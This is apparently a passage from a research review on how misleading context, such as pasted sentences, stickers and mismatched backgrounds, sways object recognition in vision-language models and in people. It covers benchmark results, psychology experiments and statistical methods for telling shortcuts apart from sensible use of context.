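To compare ways of choosing a model, Mohammad and Younis built CueDial, a benchmark in which the share of misleading questions varies from 0% to 50%. Some of its images carry a pasted sentence denying that a visible object is there. Models misled by the sentence still had high confidence, so several methods that choose a model by its confidence were more than 40 points behind the best one. Shift-Reliance Alignment stayed within 3 points. However, it did no better than source error on the sticker images, because error on the original COCO questions was almost unrelated to error on SCAM's clean photographs, and a good measure of reliance can't make up for that.

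### Why one cue cannot stand for all

A model that resists misleading text may still rely heavily on scenes. Across the 18 models used to design the method, the rank correlation between reliance on pasted sentences and reliance on scenes was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Because the interval includes zero, this doesn't show that models that rely more on one cue rely less on the other, but it gives no reason to use one measure as a substitute for the other.

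Even two kinds of text can give different results. Reliance on sentences that denied that a visible object was present correlated at −0.50 with the damage from SCAM's stickers, which name an absent object. Wording and design also matter, since for six models a new style of pasted sentence changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from a single earlier style.

Testing one cue is also a poor way to check a repair. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edits covers only some of them. Training a model to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another, so its measured reliance on scenes could fall while its reliance on text rises.

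The form of the answer also matters. When Mohammad and Younis asked models to name the object in SCAM photographs in their own words, reliance measured with yes/no questions barely correlated with reliance in the free answers (−0.02). Reliance measured with free answers did predict how much the stickers harmed performance, with a correlation of 0.79 across ten models outside the original 30. Most of the evidence for the method comes from yes/no questions about whether an object is present, and Mohammad and Younis did not test counting or attributes such as colour.

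The need for labelled images limits the method's practical use. Running every model on 650 labelled questions from the target itself and choosing the most accurate did about as well as the method on OpenImages and Objects365, and better on COCO. The detector saves work mainly when one labelled sample can serve many test sets from the same collection.

All 40 models in the study were open, and most were small. Larger commercial models can be much less sensitive to stickers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.7 points on SCAM, compared with 39 points for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. But commercial models released in 2026 still often report things that are expected but absent. In the test by Luo and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 46.9% of the missing parts and Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed 70.1%, while people noticed 98%. That test doesn't measure reliance itself, because it has no question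 about an unrelated absent part. Nobody has yet shown that reliance measured on edited images predicts the everyday errors of large commercial models.

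## How background context affects people

People also recognise objects more easily in scenes where they expect to find them, which psychologists call the scene consistency effect. A "consistent" scene is one where the object usually appears, so it acts as an aligned cue, while an "inconsistent" scene is normally a contradicting cue. Most experiments show each picture for a fifth of a second or less, which is too short for people to look around it, so the results may not hold for careful inspection.

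### Early experiments

*The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* (Gong, Xuan and colleagues, 2017) traces this research to the early 1970s, when Irving Biederman and colleagues found that people identified objects better in intact scenes than in scrambled ones. Later studies kept the scene intact and varied whether the object belonged in it. Palmer (1975) found that people shown a scene and then an object identified the object more accurately if it belonged in the scene.

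*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes a test by Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) that most later studies copied or criticised. People read the name of an object, such as "sofa", then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. A mask is a meaningless pattern that interrupts processing of the picture. People then had to say whether the object had been in the scene, and they were more accurate when it suited the setting.

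### The response-bias objection

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) argued that this advantage could be a response bias. Somebody who glimpses a living room may say "yes" to "sofa" without having seen one. Participants in the 1982 study gave more false alarms when the absent object suited the scene. Biederman and colleagues calculated sensitivity (d′), which is meant to remove such a bias, but they averaged the false alarms over suitable and unsuitable scenes.

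Averaging false alarm rates across suitable and unsuitable scenes can make people seem better at detecting objects in suitable scenes when they are not. Suppose that in suitable scenes people say "yes" to 80% of the objects that are present and 40% of those that are absent, and that in unsuitable scenes they say "yes" to 65% and 24%. Sensitivity is then about 1.1 in both kinds of scene. Averaging the two false alarm rates to 32% makes it appear to be 1.3 in suitable scenes and 0.9 in unsuitable ones. When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment, they found the advantage for suitable scenes with averaged false alarm rates but not with separate ones.

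They also changed the task. People saw the picture first and then chose between two objects that either both suited the scene or both did not. After a glimpse of a farm, for example, the options might be a chicken and a pig, so knowing that the scene was a farm would not help them choose. Hollingworth and Henderson found no advantage for objects that suited the scene in any version of this test, and concluded that people identify objects independently of the scene.

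Davenport gives several reasons to doubt that conclusion. People were always tested on the inconsistent object when a picture contained one, so they could have learned to look for whatever was out of place. The same objects and scenes also appeared many times. And someone who saw only a vague bird-like shape could still choose "chicken" over "pig", so the task might not detect differences in how well people saw the object. The first problem seems the most serious, because it would help people recognize the objects that the scene was supposed to make harder to recognize.

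### Naming an object after a glimpse

Davenport and Potter (2004) made 28 colour photographs, each with one object pasted in the foreground, and swapped the objects between pairs of scenes. For example, a sofa appeared in a living room and a zebra on the African plains, or the other way round. People saw each picture once, for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then typed what they had seen without being given any suggested answers. Twelve people took part in each experiment.

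| What people named | Consistent picture | Inconsistent picture | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| The background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

A matching background raised people's accuracy at naming objects by 14 percentage points compared with a mismatched one, and a matching object raised their accuracy at naming backgrounds by 16 points. The effect remained when people had to name both, with 69% correct when the object and background matched and 54% when they didn't.

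The last column shows that a neutral baseline is hard to find. People named objects most accurately on plain white, so even a suitable background seemed to lower accuracy by 9 points. Davenport and Potter suggest that objects have clearer outlines on white. If so, white makes objects too easy to name to serve as a baseline. Removing the object gives a fairer baseline for naming backgrounds, because the background's outer edges stay the same. Compared with that baseline, an unsuitable object lowered accuracy by 14 points and a suitable one made almost no difference.

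This design largely rules out guessing from the scene alone. Someone who saw only the living room and guessed "sofa" would also say "sofa" when the object was a zebra. That happened once in 168 inconsistent trials, and Davenport and Potter compensated by subtracting one correct answer from that person's score on consistent trials.

Other experiments have also found the effect. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, showed the original pictures to 12 Italian speakers, who named 77.4% of the consistent objects and 56.0% of the inconsistent ones. But the researchers noticed that consistent objects often matched their backgrounds in colour. For example, a priest's robes matched the church wall. So they made 56 new greyscale pictures in which the consistent and inconsistent objects had similar shapes, such as a streetlight and a living-room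 lamp. Accuracy was 63.0% for consistent objects and 49.7% for inconsistent ones, so matching colours and shapes can't explain the whole effect.

Munneke and colleagues marked the object's likely position before the picture appeared, and the mark was right about two-thirds of the time. People did better when it was right, but the scene affected them whether or not they were attending to the correct place. Overall accuracy was 52.6% when the object fit the scene and 46.4% when it didn't.

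"Background" in these studies can include other objects. In a further experiment, Davenport put two objects in each scene, and people named 65% of the objects when the two were related and 58% when they were unrelated. People were still better at naming related objects when neither suited the scene, such as a pig and a tractor in the Arctic.

### Better perception or an educated guess

Asking people to name an object doesn't rule out guesses based on partial evidence. A person who glimpses a white blob in an Arctic scene might reason that it was an igloo, but wouldn't say "igloo" if the blob were pink. Such guesses would raise accuracy in consistent pictures without producing the errors in inconsistent ones that would reveal guessing.

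Davenport tested this by showing the object and the scene one after the other, separated by a blank screen for half a second. People could still have reasoned from one to the other, but the consistency effect disappeared. It returned when the object and scene appeared together. Davenport concludes that the scene affects perception, possibly by reducing the evidence the visual system needs before it settles on a likely object.

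However, other experiments, including Palmer's, have found effects of a scene shown before the object. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), people recognized an object better when they first saw its surroundings from a photograph, even for as little as 25 milliseconds, and then the object without them. The half-second gap and the mask in Davenport's version may have weakened the scene's influence, so the disappearance of the effect there is only moderate evidence against guessing.

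*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* later complicated this dispute. The study tested 300 people online and found that they perceived objects worse when the objects suited the scene, both in a task that timed how quickly they noticed changes and in an object-discrimination task designed to be free of response bias. It was based on the idea that the brain may process expected things less because they are less surprising. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the naming results, because a kitchen could make it easier to recognise something as a kettle but harder to tell which kettle it was.

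In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) studied how people reproduce an object's state, such as how open or full it is. A kitchen makes a kettle more likely than a pinecone, but it gives little indication of how far open a laptop is. People saw a scene, then an object on top of it for 100 milliseconds, and then turned a dial to reproduce the object's state from 20 possibilities. As a control, Markov and Võ blended the consistent and inconsistent scenes into one image.

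In combined data from 116 people in two of the experiments, errors were about 9% larger with an inconsistent scene than with the control. A consistent scene made no difference. The average error was a little over three steps out of 20, so the increase was about a third of a step. The type of scene explained only 0.2% of the variation in errors. Distraction could explain this result, but a tendency to name whatever fits the scene can't easily explain it. People also had to rate how well the object and scene went together, which may have drawn their attention to the mismatch.

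Those ratings predicted errors better than the researchers' categories did, and Markov and Võ think this reflects each person's experience of where objects belong. But people gave the ratings after reporting the object's state, so barely seeing the object might have caused both a large error and a low rating.

Other work has also found that inconsistent scenes harm recognition more than consistent scenes help it. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, used scrambled images of materials as the baseline. Inconsistent scenes clearly lowered naming accuracy, while the improvement with consistent scenes was not statistically significant. An earlier study from the same group found both the harm and the benefit, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the pictures and the baseline.

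Lauer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people watched for repeated pictures. Objects that did not fit their background produced a more negative signal about 300 to 400 milliseconds after they appeared, even though nobody had to name them. A close-up of a material, such as bathroom tiles, was enough context to produce a similar response. Researchers still disagree about how much of this signal reflects identifying the object and how much reflects working out its meaning.

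### Small objects and blurred surroundings

Zhang and colleagues ran ten experiments to test which properties of a background affect object recognition, with 80 online participants in each and 64,000 trials in total. They used 2,259 images covering 55 kinds of object. A box marked the object's position for one second, then the image appeared, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and people typed one word for the object. An answer was correct if it matched one given by other people who had seen the full photograph with no time limit.

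The surroundings mattered most for small objects. The smallest objects were about as wide as a little finger at arm's length, and the largest were about eight times as wide. With everything outside the box removed, people recognised 14.0% of the smallest objects and 67.0% of the largest. Showing the full photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest but only by 1.1 for the largest.

Moderately blurring those surroundings left their benefit intact, and only heavy blurring removed it. Blurring the object did more harm than blurring the surroundings, except for the smallest objects. Cutting the photograph into four large pieces and shuffling them did not affect accuracy, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces lowered it. The content of the scene evidently helped, not just its colours, because people did slightly worse than with no surroundings when they saw a texture with similar colours and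 patterns but no recognisable scene.

People did about as well after seeing the picture for 50 milliseconds as for 200. A mask shown after 50 to 100 milliseconds made an object's surroundings less helpful, but it didn't affect how well people recognized objects shown without surroundings. Using the surroundings therefore seems to take some processing that continues after the picture has gone.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into different photographs. A congruent background came from a photograph of the same kind of object, and an incongruent one from a photograph of another kind. The table's figures for these images come from a later paper, *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). CATNet is Zhang and colleagues' model, which processes a close-up of the object alongside the whole picture. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle.

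| Viewer and object size | Original photograph | Congruent background | No surroundings | Incongruent background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, about 1° | 56.0% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| People, about 2° | 66.8% | 48.6% | 38.9% | 22.3% |
| People, about 4° | 78.9% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| People, about 8° | 88.7% | 70.7% | 77.4% | 59.0% |
| CATNet, about 1° | 37.5% | 29.2% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| CATNet, about 2° | 53.0% | 46.5% | 22.1% | 10.9% |
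| CATNet, about 4° | 72.8% | 71.2% | 38.9% | 24.5% |
| CATNet, about 8° | 81.8% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 47.6% |

People's accuracy was 12 to 27 points lower with incongruent backgrounds than with congruent ones. The difference was smallest for the smallest and largest objects. People could hardly recognise the smallest objects in any pasted picture, so an incongruent background could not lower their accuracy much. The largest objects were easier to recognise on their own, but an incongruent background still lowered accuracy by 12 points.

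Even with a congruent background, pasting lowered people's accuracy on the smallest objects by 37 points compared with the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong relative sizes, unnatural edges and the loss of cues specific to each photograph could be responsible. CATNet's accuracy fell by only 8 points, so people seem to have been much more sensitive to at least one of these changes. The absolute scores are less comparable than the drops, because CATNet chose from 55 labels while people could type any word.

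### Floating, misplaced and oversized objects

Bomatter and colleagues avoided pasting by rendering objects in a virtual home. Their 15,773 test images cover 36 kinds of object, such as mugs and microwaves. The graphics software could change one rule of ordinary scenes at a time:

- It lifted an object 25 centimetres, so that it floated.
- It put an object somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom.
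- It put an object in mid-air in an unlikely place.
- It enlarged an object to two, three or four times its normal size.

The researchers also rendered each object in its normal place and replaced the surroundings with grey or random noise for comparison. People completed about 67,000 trials across this experiment and the one with pasted images. As in the earlier study, they saw each image for 200 milliseconds and could type any word.

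Normal surroundings improved people's accuracy, especially for small objects, and each of the four changes lowered it. Small floating objects were slightly harder to recognise than objects with no surroundings, and those that were also in an unlikely place were much harder. People also did worse with enlarged objects than with normal-sized ones, although larger objects are usually easier to see.

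Not all of these changes are contradicting cues. A bathroom may lead people to mistake a microwave for a cabinet, but a floating mug doesn't look like any other object in particular. Its position may only surprise people and use up some of their 200 milliseconds. The result for enlarged objects has another possible explanation, because size is real evidence of what something is. People might reasonably call a mug four times its normal size a bucket or a plant pot, and the experiment would have counted that as an error.

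### A model that can overrule the scene

Bomatter and colleagues also built a model, CRTNet, that relies less on the scene when it has a confident view of the object. It works in four steps:

1. One network processes a crop of the object, and another processes the whole image.
2. The model makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together.
3. It estimates its confidence in the first prediction, using only the features of the object.
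4. It averages the two predictions according to that confidence.

If p is the confidence, from 0 to 1, then

final prediction = p × (prediction from the object) + (1 − p) × (prediction from the object and scene)

Suppose a mug is floating in a bathroom. From the object alone, the model gives "mug" a probability of 90%, but adding the scene lowers it to 20%. If the model's confidence in the object-only prediction is 0.9, the final probability is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. If the mug is small and blurred and the confidence is only 0.2, the final probability is 34% and depends mostly on the scene. During training, the model learns to raise its confidence when the object-only prediction tends to be right.

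The researchers trained CRTNet on ordinary photographs and then tested it on the rendered homes. Normal surroundings raised its accuracy by 4 points for both small and large objects, and all four changes lowered it. They also tested DenseNet on the pasted images, giving it only a crop of the object and a few pixels around it.

| Model and object size | Original photograph | Congruent background | No surroundings | Incongruent background |
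|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRTNet, about 1° | 50.2% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 10.6% |
| CRTNet, about 2° | 78.4% | 81.4% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| CRTNet, about 4° | 91.5% | 87.3% | 76.6% | 51.1% |
| CRTNet, about 8° | 92.9% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet, about 1° | 13.1% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet, about 2° | 45.4% | 42.3% | 46.4% | 39.7% |
| DenseNet, about 4° | 67.1% | 62.3% | 67.1% | 55.4% |
| DenseNet, about 8° | 74.9% | 67.2% | 74.9% | 63.5% |

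CRTNet only partly compensates for a misleading background. Even for the largest objects, an incongruent background lowered its accuracy by about 17 points compared with no background. Some of that loss probably comes from pasting the object into the image. DenseNet lost 11 points in the same comparison, although it received almost none of the background, and it lost 8 points even with a congruent one. The accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent backgrounds better measures the background's effect. For the largest objects, this gap was 21 points for CRTNet and 4 for DenseNet.

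Across the rendered conditions, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.36 for CATNet. Bomatter and colleagues take this as a sign that the model behaves like people, but it is weak evidence that people weigh objects against scenes the way CRTNet does. A version of CRTNet that used only its prediction from the object also reached 0.89. The correlation covers just 12 conditions, half with small objects and half with large ones, so the effect of size could account for much of it.

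The full model consistently did better than a version that lacked the confidence step and always used the scene. This supports using the step in models, whether or not people do something similar.

### When people have more time

Longer viewing changes the task because people can look again at anything odd. In several eye-movement studies that Davenport reviews, people looked longer at an object that didn't belong, such as an octopus on a farm. The studies disagree about whether people also look at such objects sooner. People may look longer because the object is harder to identify, or because it is more interesting or harder to fit into a memory of the scene.

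Gong and colleagues showed 19 students two pictures for a second and a half. After a one-second gap, the students saw the pictures again and said which, if either, had changed. They noticed changes to consistent pictures, where the object fit the scene, about as often as changes to inconsistent ones. They did better when the change made a consistent picture inconsistent or the reverse, as when a boat replaced a car on a road. However, the study used only six kinds of object over 384 trials. Markov and Võ found that the effect of the scene was clearer the first time people saw an object, so the repetition may have hidden an advantage for one kind of picture.

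With unlimited time, people can also use context on purpose. Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, replaced household objects in virtual rooms with unfamiliar shapes. People watched 40 short clips of these shapes in their usual places, then saw new clips and chose which shape was hidden behind a black box. They took about 14 seconds per answer. They did better than chance even when nobody had told them the shapes' names during training, but were far from perfect.

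Using the scene was the right strategy in that test because people had no other evidence. The test shows how quickly people learn which things go together, but not whether they would still rely on the scene if it conflicted with a shape they could see.

In none of these studies did people name a clearly visible object in a misleading scene with no time limit. Zhang and colleagues and Bomatter and colleagues gave some people unlimited time, but only with normal scenes and only to collect the correct answers. The errors people make after 200 milliseconds are therefore a poor guide to the errors they would make if they could look at a photograph for as long as they liked.

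### Judging actions and intentions

There is less evidence about how context affects people's judgements of actions, and some of it comes from still pictures. Markov and Võ describe experiments by Mudrik and colleagues in which people saw photographs of an ordinary action, such as playing with a basketball, or an odd version in which a watermelon replaced the ball. People reported the number of hands involved more precisely in the ordinary version. However, the replaced object is part of the action, so this does not test the effect of the background.

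The mime test by Cho and colleagues is closer to a cue-injection test, and the background hardly affected people's answers. But people saw the whole movement and chose from four options, which gave them much more evidence than a glimpse of a photograph would. Their scores were also so near the maximum that a small effect of the background could have gone undetected. Detecting one would require harder mimes or shorter clips.

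Intentions are harder to judge than actions because they are not directly visible. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) used videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. Viewers had to infer the wearer's goal, beliefs at that moment and next action. Four people answered questions from a set of 225 after seeing either the last 5 or the last 30 seconds of a clip.

People chose the right goal almost 90% of the time, the right belief 70% of the time and the right next action 77% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time for goals and 25% for beliefs and actions. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo, scored above 80% on goals when they had enough context, but only a little above 50% at best on beliefs and actions.

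The extra 25 seconds made almost no difference to people's average accuracy. It helped them with some questions, but on others they switched away from a correct answer. Li and colleagues suggest the longer clips may have distracted them. The study had only four participants, who watched at one and a half times normal speed, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also varied how much of the past people saw but not where the action took place, so it can't show whether a misleading setting would change their judgements of what someone intends.

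## Deciding whether a change in accuracy shows a shortcut

Suppose a model gets 85% of the items right with aligned cues and 45% right with contradicting ones. The swing of 40 points shows that the model's answers depend on which way the cue points. Concluding that the model uses a shortcut takes five steps:

1. The change is too large to be chance.
2. The cue caused the change, and not damage from the editing.
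3. The edited picture still contains enough evidence for the correct answer.
4. The model gives the cue more influence than it deserves beside that evidence.
5. The cue will sometimes mislead in the setting where people use the model.

McNemar's test checks whether accuracy changed by more than chance would explain. A matched control edit checks whether the scene caused the change, rather than the editing itself. Having people answer the items with plenty of time checks whether the scene should affect the answer. Most disagreements concern the last two questions, because researchers can accept the same accuracies and still differ over how much influence the scene should have had.

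### The case for a shortcut and the case against

A change in the model's answer suggests a shortcut because the question asks only about the bird, which is identical in every version. A model that relied on the bird's features would give the same answer over the sea and in a forest. If the model also gets the neutral version right, it can evidently recognise the gull. If people get every version right, as they almost always did in the mime test by Cho and colleagues, the evidence isn't ambiguous.

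A change in accuracy may not show a shortcut, because context is usually informative. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes objects that people can't recognise in isolation but recognise easily in their surroundings. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* reports causal evidence that expectations from a scene help people recognise degraded objects. Context also helps classifiers, which Bersch and colleagues found were about 12 to 16 points less accurate when objects appeared on black, white or noise instead of their natural backgrounds. A model that ignored the surroundings would probably make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, and even a model that used all the evidence perfectly would change in accuracy when the background changed.

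The first argument depends on the object being clear, while the second is most convincing when the object is unclear. Bayes' rule shows how much this clarity matters.

### What an ideal observer would answer

An ideal observer is a calculation that gives the best possible answer from the information available. *Why are the batteries in the microwave?* explains that researchers can compare people's performance with this optimum if they can measure the relevant properties of the pictures. For a choice between two answers, Bayes' rule says

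final odds = prior odds × object evidence × scene evidence

Each kind of evidence is a ratio that measures how many times more probable that appearance is if the correct answer is true than if the wrong one is. Suppose gulls and landbirds are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a forest favours "landbird" by 9 to 1. The table gives the odds that the bird is a gull, with the probability in brackets.

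| Object evidence | Sea (× 9) | Plain grey (× 1) | Forest (÷ 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gull, 1,000 to 1 | 9,000 to 1 (99.99%) | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) | 111 to 1 (99.1%) |
| Blurred gull, 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 (96.4%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |

The forest hardly affects the ideal observer's answer when the gull is clear, but when the gull is blurred, the observer wrongly answers "landbird". This is still the best available answer, because three out of four birds that look like this in ordinary photographs of forests would be landbirds.

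In a cue-injection test, unlike in a sample of ordinary photographs, the tester decides how often each kind of bird appears in each scene. If the tester puts half of each kind in forests, the scene gives no information about the kind of bird, and an observer who knew this would ignore it. A model can't take this into account unless someone supplies the information. The 9 to 1 ratio therefore describes the model's training data, and whether it still holds depends on where people will use the model.

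Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the bird's appearance and the scene are independent once the kind of bird is known. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) calls this weak coupling and the alternative strong coupling. The assumption could fail for gulls if photographers stand further from them at sea than inland. A small, indistinct gull would then already be evidence of the sea, and multiplying would count that evidence twice.

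### How large a swing is reasonable

In a real test, the object evidence varies from picture to picture and sometimes points the wrong way. Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate the swing of an ideal observer in that case. If d′ is its sensitivity to the object alone and the scene is worth 9 to 1, then

accuracy = Φ(d′/2 ± ln 9 / d′)

The function Φ reverses z by converting a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The sign is plus for aligned scenes and minus for contradicting ones.

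| d′ | Neutral | Aligned | Contradicting | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 99.7% | 4.5% | 95 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 98.2% | 46.1% | 52 points |
| 3 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 77.9% | 21 points |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 92.7% | 7 points |
| 5 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 2 points |

A swing of 40 points is therefore smaller than an ideal observer's when neutral accuracy is 84%, but nearly six times the ideal size when neutral accuracy is 98%. Even if the scene favored one class by 99 to 1, the ideal swing at 98% would be only about 20 points. The size of a swing is weak evidence of overreliance unless the swing persists when the object is clear.

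### Varying clarity and the cue together

A tester can look for this result by changing the clarity of the object and the direction of the cue in one experiment:

1. Start with items that people can answer correctly on the clear, neutral version.
2. Blur the object to four or more levels, from perfectly clear to barely recognisable, and keep the scene sharp.
3. Make aligned, neutral and contradicting versions at every level, with a matched control edit for each.
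4. Plot the swing against neutral accuracy at each level.

Neutral accuracy is a better horizontal axis than the amount of blur, because the same blur may reduce a model's accuracy more than a person's. If the swing shrinks toward zero as the object becomes clear, the model is using context roughly as an ideal observer would. A swing that stays large when the object is clear means the scene has too much influence on the model's answers.

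Bomatter and colleagues' test with pasted pictures comes close to this design, but uses object size instead of blur. The table gives the accuracy gaps between congruent and incongruent backgrounds, calculated from their results, in percentage points and in log-odds, where the log-odds of an accuracy are ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)].

| Object size | People, points | People, log-odds | CRTNet, points | CRTNet, log-odds |
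|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1° | 12.9 | 1.3 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| About 2° | 26.3 | 1.2 | 40.2 | 1.8 |
| About 4° | 27.2 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 1.9 |
| About 8° | 11.7 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 1.3 |

In percentage points, the background seems to affect people most when the object is mid-sized. In log-odds, its effect falls as the object grows and drops sharply at the largest size. CRTNet follows a similar pattern, but the background affects it more at every size.

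This doesn't show that CRTNet relies too much on backgrounds, because the test didn't include objects large enough to be recognized reliably without them. When even the largest objects were shown without surroundings, people failed to recognize them 23% of the time and CRTNet failed 17% of the time. Larger objects also leave less background in the picture, so the background cue may have been weaker.

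Merlo and colleagues found another sign of flexible weighting. When noise covered an object, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's correct answers became closer in meaning to the name of the scene. When noise covered the scene instead, this closeness hardly changed. This pattern fits a model that uses the scene only when the object is unclear. However, the hidden objects that a model can still name are mostly the ones the scene suggests, so analyzing only correct answers would produce some of this shift even in a model that always guessed from the scene.

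### Strong evidence or too much weight

A model may follow a cue because the cue is strong evidence or because the model gives it too much weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found a way to separate these explanations. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They used six levels of image blur and six levels of word replacement, from none of the passage to all of it, which made 36 combinations.

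They measured each model's preference for the text's answer in log-odds, and predicted it with

preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

Barua and colleagues measured the prior by asking the question alone. They measured the evidence from each source by asking the question with only that source present and subtracting the prior. They fitted the two weights on combinations with at most one degraded source, then predicted the answers to new questions across the rest of the grid. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to blend the two sources. The same weights also worked when the researchers blacked out parts of the images and made the passages less relevant.

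With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image because the text stated the answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave text about 0.6 to 0.7 times the weight it gave images, yet its answers still favored the text on one set of photographs. A tester who counted only those answers would have concluded that the model gave text too much weight.

The same method should work for scenes, though Barua and colleagues did not try it. The tester would ask the same question with the object on a grey background, with the object erased from the scene, with the complete picture, and with no picture. A scene weight above 1 would mean that the scene has more influence when shown with the object than its effect alone predicts.

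But a weight of 1 would not rule out a shortcut, because the measure of evidence comes from the model's own answers. Suppose a model treats grass as 1,000 to 1 evidence of a cow when the true ratio is 9 to 1. Even if it combined that evidence perfectly with the rest of the picture, it could still call a fairly clear sheep a cow. A tester also has to check how often such scenes actually contain the object.

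*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared six models with an ideal observer. Each model received two slightly different cues to the same quantity, one in words and one as a blurred marker in an image. The paper calculated the ideal weights from each model's errors with one cue at a time. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but mostly not enough. Their average weights on the image were 0.01 to 0.49, compared with ideal weights of 0.15 to 0.54. In a separate experiment with named and unnamed objects, the predictions for an ideal observer failed a calibration check, so the paper did not compare the models with one. Such a comparison would probably be even harder with photographs of ordinary scenes.

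### Running the same test on people

People offer a practical comparison where nobody can calculate the ideal answer. The comparison is only useful if both sides take the same test:

1. **Items.** Use the same edited pictures, including the control edits. Show each person only one version of an item, because somebody who has seen the gull at sea will recognise it in the forest. Give the model each version in a new conversation.
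2. **Instructions.** Use the same wording, and tell both or neither that the surroundings may mislead.
3. **Answer format.** Offer the same options in a random order, or let both answer freely and score them by the same rule.
4. **Viewing conditions.** Show people the picture at the resolution the model receives, with no time limit. A brief glimpse can be a separate condition.
5. **Enough people.** Run a pilot to estimate how much people and items vary, and resample both when calculating the uncertainty.
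6. **Agreement.** Compare the answers item by item as well as the averages.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that careful comparisons between people and algorithms support accurate claims about the algorithms. These comparisons can't remove every difference between the two. Bomatter and colleagues call a completely fair comparison nearly impossible because people have decades of visual experience.

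Item-by-item agreement can show whether the same pictures fool both sides. Suppose a typical person gets 30 of 200 contradicting items wrong and the model gets 110 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 16.5 items and both right on 76.5, so they would agree on 46.5% of the items. If they actually share 28 errors, they agree on 58%. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance is

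(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (58% − 46.5%) / (100% − 46.5%) = 0.21

This value is higher than it looks, because the model makes so many more errors than the person that the highest possible value here is 0.25. The model misclassifies nearly every picture that the person misclassifies. Some of those pictures may be ambiguous, so the tester should look at them before attributing the errors to a flaw in the model. Only the model made the other 82 errors.

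### Forty points against ten

Suppose a model scores 85% with aligned cues and 45% with contradicting ones, while people score 95% and 85%. The model's accuracy drops by 40 points and people's by 10, so the model's drop is four times as large. In log-odds, the drops are about 1.94 and 1.21, so the model's is only 1.6 times as large.

| | Aligned | Contradicting | Swing in points | Swing in log-odds |
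|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% (1.73) | 45% (−0.20) | 40 | 1.9 |
| People | 95% (2.94) | 85% (1.73) | 10 | 1.2 |

The model's swing is now only 1.6 times as large as people's. People started with 19 right answers for every wrong one, so their odds could fall a lot without adding many errors. If the contradicting cue had reduced their odds by the same factor as the model's, their accuracy would have fallen to 73% instead of 85%.

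Even the ratio of 1.6 is fragile. If people pressed the wrong key on 3% of the items, their accuracies without those slips would be 97.9% and 87.6%, and their swing would be 1.9 in log-odds, the same as the model's. Including a few very easy items can help estimate the rate of slips. Small samples also make the comparison uncertain. With 200 independent answers behind each accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two swings would be about 20 to 40 points, but in log-odds it would run from −0.2 to 1.6, which includes zero.

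Percentage points measure harm better than log-odds do, because users experience errors. Log-odds are better for comparing the cue's effect on the model with its effect on people who start from a different accuracy. But they are a poor test for a shortcut, because an ideal observer's swing in log-odds never disappears. In the calculation above, that swing falls only from 2.7 to 2.5 as d′ rises from 4 to 5, while the swing in percentage points falls from 7 to 2.

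### Performance, competence and fair tests

A model that answers "landbird" may still represent the gull correctly. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system does (performance) from what it knows (competence). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because they control their hands poorly.

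The found-but-lost errors in ViT-B/16 and the leg-counting classifier built by Vo and colleagues suggest that some vision models can also hold evidence that their answers don't reflect. A change in accuracy is therefore evidence about performance, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to recognise the object.

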